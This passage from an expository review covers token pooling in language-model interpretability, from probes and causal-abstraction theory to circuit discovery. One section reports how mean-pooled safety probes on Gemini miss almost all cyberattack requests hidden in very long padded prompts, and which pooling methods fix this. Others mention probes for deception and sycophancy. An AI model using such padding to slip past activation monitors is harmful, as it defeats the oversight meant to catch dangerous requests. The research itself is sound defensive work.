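The hubs' connections may even come from a few extreme values. Almost 40 of the 50 neurons that were best connected on average were hubs for every text tested. Transformers often produce very large activations at the first token, and Zheng and colleagues' formula includes that token. If two neurons both reach 100 at the first token of a 500-token text, but are unrelated and have a variance of 1 over the other 499, their correlation over the whole text is 0.95. Such neurons could be essential to the model even though they are unrelated at almost every token.

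Correlations are enough for some purposes. Liu's group later used functional networks as fingerprints to detect whether someone has copied and modified another developer's model. In *FNF* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2026), the best-matching networks in Llama 2 7B and its chat version had a correlation of 0.95 across tokens. The method depends on these patterns surviving further training, regardless of which neuron drives which.

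### Links from one layer to the next

A graph can avoid the same-layer problem by connecting only features in different layers. In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) draw an arrow from a feature in one layer to a feature in the next if the two have a correlation above 0.9 across the tokens of a prompt. Every arrow therefore points in a direction that the architecture permits.

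Correlation is still weak evidence for any single arrow. Many features are active at only one token of a short prompt. If two features are both active only at the word "China", their correlation is exactly 1. One may drive the other, or both may respond separately to the word. The residual stream also carries information to later layers unchanged, so an arrow may connect two features that read the same information at different layers.

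Deng and colleagues instead rely on groups of connected features. In Gemma 2 2B, they found one group for China, another for Nigeria, and others for relations such as "capital city". They asked the model for China's capital, and when they switched off the China features and amplified the Nigeria ones as it ran, it could answer "Abuja". Replacing one country with another in this way succeeded in 96% of cases on average, compared with 75% for replacing words in translation questions and 48% for replacing verbs in grammar and vocabulary questions.

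These experiments support a causal claim about each group as a whole, since changing the group changes the answer predictably. They don't test the arrows inside the group, so a group whose features each acted on the answer separately could pass the same test.

A much larger study found groups that seem to work that way. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, ran Llama-3.1-8B on ten million prompts. At the last token of each prompt, they estimated every neuron's influence on the predicted word. They did this by multiplying the neuron's activation by the gradient, the rate at which the word's log-probability changes with that activation. They then linked neurons that were influential on the same prompts more often than expected by chance, and divided the graph into communities.

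They tested the communities on ten million new prompts. They counted a community as necessary if removing it changed the prediction, and as sufficient if the prediction stayed the same when they removed nearly all the other feed-forward neurons in the same layers. Communities that met both criteria accounted for the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of the prompts, and of at least twelve layers on 3.3%.

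One community promotes words that begin with a vowel after "an". Its six neurons are in different layers, between layers 2 and 14, so the architecture would allow each to influence the next. But removing any one neuron does almost no damage, while removing several at once can disrupt the prediction. Shilov and colleagues compare this to redundant voting. The links among the neurons therefore probably reflect parallel contributions to the same word, not a chain of influence from the lowest layer to the highest.

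## What has pooling been found to hide or reveal?

A coarse readout can be useful even if it cannot support a causal graph. A monitor that looks for dangerous requests, for example, only has to detect whether a text contains one. Several research groups have compared coarse and fine readouts of the same model, and no pooling method performed best in every comparison.

### Averages that capture meaning

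Averaging works best for capturing what a text is about. In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026) gave the language model Qwen3-14B 1,024 image captions and asked it to imagine each scene. They recorded the final layer's activation at each of the 128 tokens in each reply. They checked whether captions with similar activations belonged to images that a separate vision model treated as similar. The score is 1 if the two sets of similarities match perfectly and about 0 if they are unrelated.

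| Readout | Match with the vision model |
|---|---|
| Mean over generated tokens | 0.41 |
| Maximum of each coordinate | 0.35 |
| Attention-weighted mean | 0.29 |
| Best single generated token | 0.29 |
| Mean over prompt tokens | 0.18 |

In a related test, a caption's nearest neighbor matched its image's nearest neighbor in 5.2% of cases when the researchers averaged over the generated tokens, compared with 0.8% when they used only the last one. The last token is a weak baseline because they cut off each reply after 128 tokens, sometimes in midsentence (one sample reply ends with the word "Now"). The best single token is a fairer comparison because they picked its position with hindsight, and the mean still clearly beat it.

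Wang and colleagues argue that averaging helps because different tokens contain complementary information about the scene. The benefit disappeared when they matched captions with the wrong images, so it is not an artifact of the score. But averaging might help simply because it cancels out variation unrelated to the scene, and that benefit would also disappear with the wrong images. Suppose each activation is the sum of a part about the scene, which has variance 1 and is the same at every token, and a part about the next word, which has variance 4 and is independent across tokens. The scene then accounts for 20% of the variance at a single token but 97% of the variance in an average over 128 tokens.

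Averaging over the prompt's tokens worked no better than using the best single tokens near the end, probably because earlier tokens cannot draw on later ones and so describe only part of the caption. Averaging over layers also worked only about as well as using the best single layer.

### Last token, mean or maximum?

Averaging loses most of its advantage when researchers want to detect one particular property. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, used probes to separate true answers from false ones and positive reviews from negative ones in three models. The table gives each probe's AUROC, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

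| Property | Model | Last token | Change with the mean | Change with the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.957 | −0.016 | −0.051 |
| Truth | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.957 | −0.007 | −0.092 |
| Truth | Gemma 3 12B | 0.969 | −0.013 | −0.101 |
| Sentiment | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.983 | +0.006 | −0.043 |
| Sentiment | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.968 | +0.015 | −0.078 |
| Sentiment | Gemma 3 12B | 0.982 | +0.009 | −0.054 |

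Using the mean made no statistically significant difference for sentiment. For truth, it was slightly worse in all three models, and the difference was statistically significant in Llama and Gemma. Sadeghi and Becker suggest that averaging doesn't hurt the results for sentiment because sentiment is expressed throughout a review. The truth of an answer, however, may depend on its last word. "The capital of Australia is Sydney" becomes false only at "Sydney", and an average gives most of its weight to the earlier words.

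The maximum was significantly worse in all six cases, but the comparison put it at a disadvantage. The researchers fitted a new probe to the averaged activations, while for the maximum they applied a probe fitted to last tokens to every token. A probe fitted to all the tokens might have done better.

In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) compared last-token, mean and learned attention pooling for three properties in Llama 3.1 8B: deception, high stakes and sycophancy (the tendency to agree with users who are wrong). The best method depended on the property and the data. They also note that last-token pooling did worse than both mean and attention pooling in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*.

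Researchers also have to decide which tokens to include. In the high-stakes data, 53% of the tokens in a training example belonged to the fixed template that marks where each turn of a conversation begins and ends. Bajwa and Poesio removed them because they diluted the pooled signal. This dilution causes trouble when the template's share varies between texts, because the same request then produces a different average in a short text than in a long one. A constant share would do little harm, since a probe could compensate with larger weights.

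### What survives in a sentence

In *Mechanistic Decomposition of Sentence Representations*, Tehenan, Natarajan and colleagues (2025) examined which features contribute most to an average. They studied models that turn sentences into vectors for uses such as search. In their main analysis, they used a small model, MiniLM, broke each token's activation into a few features from a set of 64, and calculated how much each feature added to the sentence's mean. A feature contributes a lot if its average value is high and its direction is close to that of the sentence's vector.

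Nouns, verbs and proper nouns contributed the most. Among grammatical roles, the main word of the sentence (usually its verb), subjects and objects contributed the most. Punctuation and a feature that responded mainly to numerals contributed far less. An average may therefore be good for finding sentences on the same topic but poor for telling a dose of 4 milligrams from one of 400.

These contributions partly reflect how common each type of word is, because the researchers added them up over a large collection of text. A small contribution also doesn't prove that the information is gone, since a probe can still read a weak feature if little else in the average points in the same direction. MiniLM is a favorable case for averaging because its developers trained it to produce useful sentence vectors, unlike chatbots.

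Averaging loses the pattern of activity across tokens. A feature with a value of 1 at each of ten tokens has the same mean as one with a value of 10 at one token and 0 at the other nine. Tehenan and colleagues point out that mean pooling does not distinguish steady activity from an occasional spike.

### A short attack in a long prompt

Losing spikes is a serious problem for monitors. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested probes that read the activations of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts, then tested them on prompts that combined a request with very large amounts of code. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

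| How the probe combines token scores | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention-weighted mean | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0% |
| Attention-weighted mean, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Highest score from each attention head of the probe, added up | 8.4% | 0% | 44.0% |
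| Highest attention-weighted mean over ten tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |

Mean pooling missed almost every attack in a long prompt. Suppose a probe scores each harmless token −1 and each attack token 8, and flags the prompt if the mean is above 0. An attack of 200 tokens in a prompt of 400 gives a mean of 3.5. The same attack in a prompt of 900,000 tokens gives a mean of −0.998, almost the same as the −1 for a prompt with no attack.

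A probe that learns which tokens matter can still dilute an attack, because its weights have to add up to 1. Even if each attack token received 100 times the weight of a harmless one, the attack would have only about 2% of the total weight in the long prompt.

Results with a moving average show that the activations still contained the signal. This monitor uses a linear probe trained in the same way as the one for the mean. At each token it averages the current score with the previous moving average, and it reports the highest value. Because it keeps a value for every token, a burst of high scores produces the same peak however long the prompt is. Replacing the mean with the moving average cut the share of long attacks missed from 99.1% to 1.7%.

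Taking the highest value creates the opposite problem, because a longer prompt has more chances to produce a high score by accident. If each harmless token independently has a one-in-a-million chance of triggering the alarm, the chance of a false alarm is 0.1% for a prompt of 1,000 tokens and 59% for a prompt of 900,000 tokens. The moving average also flagged 75% of harmless conversations about computer security.

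The monitor that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests takes an attention-weighted mean over each ten-token window and keeps the highest result. Averaging reduces the effect of a single stray score, but an attack of ten tokens or more can still fill a whole window. Training on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much. These results informed the monitors that Google now uses in Gemini.

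The average therefore failed even at detection, the task it is supposed to be good enough for. It works when a property is present throughout the text, or when new texts have about the same share of relevant tokens as the training texts. Neither condition can be safely assumed if an attacker can choose how much padding to add.

### Does a forbidden concept fade?

Two readouts can also suggest different accounts of what happens inside a model. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, asked whether telling a model to avoid a concept removes that concept from its activations. The title refers to a psychology experiment in which people struggled not to think of a white bear.

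They combined 17 concepts with 136 requests, such as "Describe an arctic environment", and added an instruction like "Do not mention white bear" or "Include white bear in the description". They trained probes to detect each concept in Llama 3.1 8B and left out replies that used a forbidden word. The table gives the average probe scores at the layer where forbidding the concept had the largest effect.

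| Readout | Layer | No instruction | "Do not mention" | "Include" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | 3 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.37 |
| Mean over tokens | 1 | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Only the tokens associated with the concept | 4 | 0.07 | 0.88 | 0.87 |

At the last token, the effect of "do not mention" peaked in the first four layers and then faded. In the mean over tokens, it stayed high through nearly all the layers. The last-token result suggests that the model briefly represents the forbidden concept and then suppresses it, but the mean suggests that the concept persists.

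The early peak at the last token may have more to do with word order than with suppression. "Do not mention white bear" puts the concept at the end of the prompt, where even an early layer could copy it from the neighboring words. "Include white bear in the description" ends with other words, and its score at layer 3 was 0.37, no higher than with no instruction. Giving both instructions the same ending would be a simple way to check this.

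The lasting signal in the mean also has a simple explanation, which is that the prompt contains the name of the concept. At layer 0, where an activation contains only the word itself, the tokens associated with the concept already scored 0.80, whether the instruction was to include or avoid the concept. This information stays in the residual stream unless a later layer erases it, so the mean can show a strong signal even if the model does nothing further with the word.

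Ramnauth and Scassellati tried to rule this out with instructions that describe the concept without naming it, such as "a large white mammal living in arctic regions". The effect remained in the mean. But a probe for white bears could respond to closely related words in these descriptions, such as "white" and "arctic". In Mistral 7B, the effect was largest at layer 0, before the model had done more than look up each word.

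Averaging revealed that the concept was still readable at earlier tokens, where attention heads in later layers could retrieve it. But averaging also hid the concept's rise and fall at the last token, which matters because the model predicts the next word from that position. We need both readouts to see that the concept faded at the last token and remained at earlier ones, and neither shows whether the model used it.

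The researchers also found that attention to the concept's tokens, averaged over all heads, was 0.002 lower under "do not mention" than under "include", but 0.068 higher in one head in layer 14. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads, so this head adds less than 0.0001 to the overall average. Word order could also explain part of this difference, since some heads may attend mostly to nearby words.

### Effects that cancel

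Researchers can lose information by averaging effects as well as activations. To find a circuit, the small part of a model that performs a given task, they often estimate the effect of each connection between two components. They ask how much the model's output would change if the first component sent the second the signal from a slightly different prompt. A common approximation is

effect ≈ (z* − z) · ∇M

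where z is the first component's output on the original prompt and z* its output on the altered one. M measures the model's preference for the right answer, and ∇M is its gradient with respect to the second component's input. Every connection has a separate effect at each token, but automatic methods usually add these up before deciding which connections belong to the circuit.

Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, identified two errors that come from summing a connection's effects across tokens. The first is cancellation. A connection with an effect of +10 at one token and −9 at another has a total of 1, so it ranks below a connection with a single effect of +2. The second is overestimating connections that have small effects at many tokens. A connection with an effect of 1 at each of 15 tokens ranks above one with an effect of 10 at a single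 token.

They measured both errors in GPT-2 Small on sentences like the earlier one about Mary and John. To measure cancellation, they ranked the connections by total effect, then again by total effect ignoring the sign of each effect. The top 1% of connections differed by 17.1% between the two rankings, compared with 3.9% when one method was applied to different samples of sentences. To measure overestimation, they compared the total size of each connection's effects with its largest effect at any token. This changed 17.5% of the top 1%, compared with 3.6% for different samples.

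More than four-fifths of the top connections stayed the same, so summing effects over tokens gives a usable first list. But the errors are several times larger than the variation between samples, and more data would not remove them.

Haklay and colleagues then built circuits that treat the same connection at different tokens separately. They also included the links that attention heads use to move information between tokens. A graph with one node per head can show that a head matters, but not which token it read from or wrote to. On prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", the new circuits needed far fewer connections than the old ones to reproduce the model's behavior about as well. Much of the reduction comes from no longer including a connection at every token when it matters at only one.

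Sentences of different lengths make this harder, because the fifth token may be a subject in one sentence and a verb in another. The researchers therefore divided each prompt into labeled spans, such as "subject" or "start year", and added up the effects within each span. This is also pooling, on a smaller scale, and the choice of spans affects the result. In the prompts about wars, the model must give an end year later than 41, so the last two digits of 1741 matter differently from the first two. When a language model designed the spans without information about which tokens mattered, it put all four digits together. Small circuits built with these spans matched GPT-2's behavior less well than small circuits built with spans that split the year in two, but larger circuits matched it better.

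### Good at detecting, poor at tracing causes

A detector only has to produce different values for texts with and without some property. To trace a cause, researchers also need to know where and in what order things happened. A readout can be excellent for detection while containing almost none of the information needed to trace a cause.

When Wang and colleagues scored each generated token separately, the match with the vision model rose and fell in phases as the language model wrote a generic opening, repeated the prompt, recalled facts and described the scene. They then placed the phrase "Let me recall what I know" at the start of a more direct reply. The match rose sharply at that phrase, before the reply contained any details of the scene, which suggests that the phrase itself changed the language model's state.

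Shuffling the recorded activations destroyed the phases, but it cannot change the mean over all 128 tokens, which was the best readout of meaning in the comparison. Someone with only that mean could identify the scene fairly well but could not tell that the rise followed the phrase.

Order also matters in Sarfati and colleagues' work on models that forecast world events. They argue that pooling over a model's written reasoning recovers information that no single token retains, and their pooled probes were useful detectors. When they removed a news article from the prompt, changes in the probes' output correlated at 0.57 with changes in the model's forecast. For changes in the written reasoning, the correlation was only 0.22.

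In another experiment, they made a model give its forecast before it had done any reasoning. The forecast and the model's confidence in it were already mostly the same as after it reasoned, and the reasoning improved accuracy only slightly. A probe pooled over the reasoning could not have revealed this, because pooling discards the order of the activations. A researcher who relied on that probe alone might credit the reasoning with a forecast that the model had largely settled on beforehand.

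## When can a pooled activation count as a cause?

An average of a model's activations might not cause anything, even if researchers kept the order of the activations. If X causes Y, setting X to a particular value should have a definite effect on Y. But many different sets of activations have the same average, and they may affect the rest of the model differently. If they do, setting the average to 0.5 has no single effect, however exactly we record the model.

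### Total cholesterol

In the best-known example of this problem, from *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (Spirtes and Scheines, 2004), hypothetical researchers conclude that high total cholesterol causes heart disease and recommend diets that lower it. They don't know that one kind of cholesterol, LDL, causes heart disease while the other, HDL, prevents it. The table gives invented probabilities of heart disease for this case and for another in which only total cholesterol matters.

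| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Heart disease if the two kinds have opposite effects | Heart disease if only the total matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| High | Low | Medium | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| High | High | High | 0.3 | 0.8 |

When HDL and LDL have opposite effects on heart disease, setting total cholesterol to medium gives a 10% chance of disease if HDL is high and an 80% chance if LDL is high. Spirtes and Scheines call this an ambiguous manipulation, because the total doesn't determine the levels of HDL and LDL, which are the actual causes. Observing people doesn't resolve the ambiguity, because the observed rate depends on how common each kind is. If 20% of people have high HDL and 40% independently have high LDL, 61% of those with medium total cholesterol have heart disease, which matches neither figure.

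A randomized trial would not reveal the problem either, because it would give a clear result for the drug it tested and no sign that another drug might change total cholesterol by the same amount but have the opposite effect on the heart. Spirtes and Scheines think a single number is misleading here and would rather report the whole range of possible effects, or "can't tell". Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, attribute a real dispute to this ambiguity, in which some diet experiments found that raising total cholesterol increased heart disease and others found that it reduced it.

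When heart disease depends only on total cholesterol, both ways of reaching a medium total give a 0.3 probability of the disease, so total cholesterol has a definite effect on it. Its effect on something else may still be ambiguous. In the example, HDL also causes a second disease, whose probability is 0.9 when HDL is high and 0.2 when it is low, and a medium total can occur with either HDL level.

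### A condition for coarse variables

A coarse variable has a definite effect only if all the detailed states that share a coarse value lead to the same coarse outcome when we set them. In *Abstracting Causal Models*, Beckers and Halpern (2018) warn against replacing the variables X, Y and Z with their sum if different values with the same sum lead to different outcomes.

The outcomes have to agree in every case, not just on average. *Comparing Causal Frameworks* (2023) allows several versions of a treatment to be merged into one if they all give the same outcome for every individual. Suppose one version of a drug cures only men and another cures only women. Both cure half of a mixed group, but a model that treats them as one drug can't predict what will happen to any particular patient. Likewise, two changes to a language model's activations could lower its accuracy equally while causing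 errors on different questions.

Rubenstein and colleagues turned the condition into a relation between two causal models, one detailed and one coarse. A function τ converts each detailed state into a coarse one, for example by taking averages. Another function, ω, converts each permitted intervention on the detailed model into an intervention on the coarse model. The coarse model is an "exact transformation" of the detailed one if, for every permitted intervention i,

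τ(P[do(i)]) = Q[do(ω(i))]

Here P[do(i)] is the probability distribution of the detailed variables after the intervention i, and Q[do(ω(i))] is the distribution of the coarse variables after the corresponding intervention ω(i). As Beckers and Halpern explain, the equation means that we get the same answer whether we intervene on the detailed model and then summarize the result, or summarize the intervention and carry it out on the coarse model. If this is always true, we say that intervening and summarizing commute.

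Rubenstein and colleagues also require ω to respect the order of interventions. If we can turn one detailed intervention into another by adding a step, we must be able to do the same with their coarse versions. Otherwise, adding a step in the detailed model might require us to undo an earlier intervention in the coarse one.

For averages in a linear system, they prove a simple rule. Let n variables W drive m variables Z, and write the weights in a table with one column for each W. If every column has the same sum, a, the averages form a valid causal model:

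Z̄ = (an/m)W̄ + noise

The rule requires each W to have the same total effect on the Zs. Rubenstein and colleagues print the coefficient as a/m, but Beckers and Halpern give the correct version. The permitted interventions set all the Ws together, all the Zs together, or both. Setting a single W is not an intervention on the average, because the other Ws still help determine it.

A related theorem about systems that settle down supports the long-run coefficient of 2 in the earlier two-region example, as long as the intervention holds X fixed throughout.

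### Two token positions

The rule for averages shows when a token mean can be a cause. Suppose two token positions carry values that always sum to 1, and an attention head in a later layer reads only position 2. The table compares this head with one that reads the sum of both positions.

| Position 1 | Position 2 | Mean | Head that reads position 2 | Head that reads the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
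| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

For the head that reads position 2, setting the mean to 0.5 can produce any output from 0 to 1. No coarse model with the mean as its only input could predict the output, because the same mean can produce different outputs. The weights on the two positions are 0 and 1, so they fail the test of equal sums.

The test succeeds for the head that reads the sum, whose weights are both 1. With n = 2 and m = 1, the formula gives an output of twice the mean. Setting the mean to 0.5 now produces 1, and setting it to 0.8 produces 1.6, whichever pair of values we use. The mean discards as much information as before, but this head doesn't use the discarded information.

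Recordings would not show the difference, because the two values always sum to 1 in ordinary texts. The recorded mean therefore never changes and can't correlate with either head's output. The mean is a valid cause of one head's output, but we could discover this only by setting the positions to values that don't occur naturally.

An experiment can also hide a mean's ambiguity by always changing the mean in the same way. If we add 0.1 to both positions, the mean rises by 0.1, and so does the output of the head that reads position 2. If we instead add 0.2 to position 1 alone, the mean rises by the same 0.1 but the output doesn't change. Researchers who steer a model by adding one vector at every token measure a real effect, but other ways of changing the mean by the same amount may have different effects.

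A real attention head comes close to reading an average if it spreads its weight evenly over the tokens, but not if it gives 95% of its weight to one token. The mean has a definite effect on the model's final answer only if the combined influence of all the later components depends on the mean alone. That is unlikely when the answer depends on one word, such as "Sydney" in a false statement about Australia's capital.

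### From averages to algorithms

Beckers and Halpern objected that exact transformations are too easy to find when the definition permits few interventions. If the only permitted intervention is to leave the system alone, and each model always runs in the same circumstances, two unrelated models can be exact transformations of each other. Fitting a graph only to recorded activations is a similarly weak test, because the graph has to match the model only when nobody intervenes.

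They therefore proposed stricter definitions, in which the coarse model must match the detailed one in all circumstances and τ determines which interventions correspond. The strictest, constructive abstraction, also requires every intervention on the coarse model to have a counterpart in the detailed one. It sorts the detailed variables into separate groups, one for each coarse variable, and may leave some detailed variables out.

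The groups must not overlap, because we may be unable to set overlapping summaries independently. Beckers and Halpern describe a square image of 10,000 black or white pixels, summarized by the number of black pixels in its upper half and in its left half. If all 5,000 pixels in the upper half are black, at least 2,500 in the left half must be too. Averages over overlapping spans of tokens can restrict one another in the same way if the activations have upper and lower limits.

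*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) applied constructive abstraction to neural networks, and Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, developed it into a general theory of how to explain them. The detailed model L is the network, and the coarse model H is an algorithm that people can understand. For each permitted intervention I, they require

τ(Solve(L with I)) = Solve(H with ω(I))

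where "Solve" means running the model and reading off the values of all its variables. There are no probabilities, because a network's activations follow exactly from its input. In the example with the sum, let I set the two positions to 0.2 and 0.8. Running the network gives an output of 1 and a mean of 0.5. Setting the mean to 0.5 in the algorithm "double the mean" gives the same two numbers.

Geiger and colleagues show that any such simplification consists of three operations: leaving out variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values of a variable into one. Token averaging uses the last two. It first combines the activations at all tokens into one long list, which loses no information, and then treats all lists with the same mean as identical. In the two-position example, the ambiguity comes entirely from merging values.

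Merging values can also improve an explanation. Geiger and colleagues borrow a philosopher's example of a bird trained to peck at anything red. Saying that crimson made the bird peck is misleading, because it would also have pecked at scarlet. The coarser variable "red" describes the cause better than the exact shade.

A pooled average that fails the exact test may still be a good approximation. Suppose a head gives position 1 a weight of 0.4 and position 2 a weight of 0.6, and we predict its output from the unweighted mean of the two values. If both values lie between 0 and 1, the error is at most 0.1. If they are also independent and uniformly distributed, the average error is about 0.033. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) uses the worst-case error, while Geiger and colleagues also allow the average error over a chosen set of interventions. The worst-case error is safer for a monitor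 because an average can hide large errors on rare inputs.

### Can a flexible mapping fit any algorithm?

Researchers usually don't know which variables inside a network correspond to the steps of an algorithm. A concept may be spread over many neurons, so they train a reversible map from the activations to new coordinates. They then look for one step of the algorithm in a few of those coordinates.

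Researchers test the match between the network and the algorithm with interchange interventions. They run the network on two inputs, the base and the source, and copy the chosen coordinates from the source run into the base run. They then make the corresponding swap in the algorithm. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

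Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that this test becomes meaningless if the map can be as complicated as we like. Under five assumptions, such a map can perfectly match any network that performs a task to any algorithm for that task. The two most important assumptions are that every input produces a different internal state and that some internal state produces each possible output. The first lets the map recover the input. The second lets it turn every swap into a state that gives the answer the algorithm requires, so the map in effect runs the algorithm itself.

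Their experiments confirmed that researchers can find such maps in practice. They used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters and sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The algorithm has one internal variable, which records the order of the names. With a flexible map, even untrained models with random weights matched the algorithm perfectly. The two smallest trained models also matched it well, although they could not do the task.

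Sutter and colleagues offer part of a reply. The theorem proves only that a perfect map exists, and they compare that map to extreme overfitting. A map they trained on sentences with one set of names had low accuracy on sentences with different names, but their maps did work on new test data when the training and test sentences could share names. An ordinary test on held-out data may therefore miss the problem, so researchers have to choose test inputs that differ meaningfully from the training inputs.

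Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, connect the problem to an old debate in philosophy. An early theory held that a physical system runs a program if we can map its states onto the program's states so that the transitions match. Critics argued that such mappings are so easy to find that almost anything would count as running almost any program. Geiger, Harding and Icard respond that we should ask which mappings are admissible, and that generalization and prediction are the best guide to the answer. This standard is sensible because an explanation that predicts the results of new interventions is more useful than one that only fits old ones. But it doesn't settle how complicated a mapping can be before we should stop trusting it.

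Another reply is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. In the largest Pythia model, linear maps came close to a perfect match only after full training, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's performance. Sutter and colleagues had the intuition that this favors linear maps but could not justify it formally. The linear maps were also sometimes more accurate than the model, which suggests that they too had learned some of the task.

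A plain token mean largely avoids the objection because its formula is fixed in advance, not trained to match an algorithm. The objection applies if researchers train the pooling weights, or a map applied to the pooled activations, until interventions give the answers they expect. They can then check the result by repeating the procedure on a model with random weights. If it works equally well there, the match isn't evidence of anything the model has learned.

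### Simple maps can mislead too

Restricting the map to linear functions doesn't remove every false match. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine a model that chooses "is" or "are" according to whether the subject is singular or plural. They add a neuron that records the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything. A linear map can still combine this neuron with the direction that controls the verb, making it look as if the model uses gender to choose the verb.

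Suppose the gender neuron is −3 for "man" and 3 for "woman", and the verb direction is −1 for both because both are singular. If the verb direction were positive, the model would write "are". The map's new coordinate lies halfway between the gender and verb directions. If we copy this coordinate from a sentence about a woman into one about a man, the gender and verb values both rise by 3. The verb value goes from −1 to 2, so the model writes "are", even though gender never affects its choice of verb when it runs normally.

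The researchers call the false variable a parasite feature. They used trained linear maps to find such features in two real tasks, grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. They conclude that matching an algorithm under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning* (2026) makes the related point that, for exact transformations, agreement under intervention doesn't establish where in the network each variable of the algorithm is represented.

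A token mean can be a parasite feature without any training. For example, positions 1 and 2 might both be 0 in one text, and be 1 and 0 in another. The means are then 0 and 0.5. If we copy the second text's mean into the first and leave the difference between the positions unchanged, both positions become 0.5. The output of the head that reads only position 2 rises from 0 to 0.5, as if the head had responded to the value at position 1. But it never reads that position, and its output is 0 when the model processes either text normally.

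## Do interventions settle what coarse readouts leave open?

A researcher who thinks one part of a language model affects another can test this by changing the first part and running the model again on the same text. Any difference in the second part must then come from the change. Neuroscientists have no test this precise, because fMRI only records activity and even an electrode in the brain stimulates many neurons at once. They also can't replay the same moment without the stimulation.

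### Changing one activation at a time

Activation patching uses three runs of the model. Suppose the original prompt is "The capital of France is" and the altered one is "The capital of Italy is". We run the model on each prompt and record the activations. We then run it on the altered prompt again, but replace the activation at one layer and token with the one from the original run, and the later layers continue from there. If the model now answers "Paris", that single activation was enough to change the answer.

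A recovery score measures partial effects. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, use

recovery = 1 − D(patched) / D(altered)

where D is the distance between a run's next-token probabilities and those of the original run. If D is 2 without the patch and 0.5 with it, the recovery is 0.75. A score of 1 means that the patch fully restores the original output, and a negative score means that it makes the output worse.

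Patching can also test a single connection. Suppose a head in layer 10 receives a value of 5 at token 7, of which a head in layer 5 contributed 3. On the altered prompt, the layer-5 head contributes only 1. We replace the 3 with that 1, so the layer-10 head receives 3 while every other component still receives 5. If the layer-10 head's output changes, the layer-5 head affects it directly, because the change had no other route. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Maynard and colleagues, 2026) describes a whole circuit in these terms. Each connection carries its message from either the original or the altered prompt, and a circuit is a small set of connections that reproduces the behavior when all the others carry messages from the altered prompt.

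Ablation removes what a component contributes, by replacing its output with zero, with its average over many texts, or with its value on another text. Steering adds a vector to an activation:

a → a + λw

Here w is a direction, often one a probe has learned, and λ is the steering strength. Ablation tests whether the model's output depends on something already present, while steering tests whether adding more of it would change the output.

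### What to put in place of an activation

The result of an ablation can depend entirely on the value that replaces a neuron's activation. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) tested a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, on choosing a country's capital from two options. Yavuz selected 12 neurons that seemed to matter most. Setting them to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while setting 12 random neurons to zero did almost nothing. The effect also appeared on reworded and new questions.

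But when Yavuz replaced the same neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions, the preference hardly moved. The activations typically had a size of 2.53 and differed from their mean by only 0.12. The model relied on a nearly constant output from these neurons, which gave it little information about which capital is right.

Both results are correct, but an arrow in a causal graph usually implies that one part passes information to another, so replacing activations with values from other texts is the more relevant test. When Zheng and colleagues set well-connected neurons to zero, some of the damage may have come from removing a constant rather than information.

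Even the circuit used as ground truth can depend on the kind of ablation. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) tested three automatic circuit-finding methods on tiny transformers with known programs. Zeroing activations and resampling them gave different "true" circuits for the same model. All three methods could recover the true circuit perfectly, but only when they used the same kind of ablation that was used to define it.

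### Readable directions that don't steer

Researchers can sometimes read a variable almost perfectly without being able to control the model through it. Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, studied six Pythia models, with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points in training and on four kinds of simple task. Xun trained a linear probe to read the target variable from the residual stream, then added the probe's direction to the activation at the same place. The outcome was the change in the answer score, which is the logit (the model's raw score) of the right token minus the highest logit of any other. Xun compared this change with the effects of equally large pushes in random directions:

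z = (effect − mean random effect) / standard deviation of the random effects

The probes had an AUROC of at least 0.990 in every model from the first checkpoint, at training step 1,000. But steering had no detectable effect in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, where z lay between −2 and 2. In four combinations, all within the first 2,000 steps, steering toward the right answer made the model less likely to choose it, and in one it made the model more likely to. About two of 48 results would fall outside this range by chance, so the one positive result may be noise, though four negative results would rarely occur so close together in training by chance.

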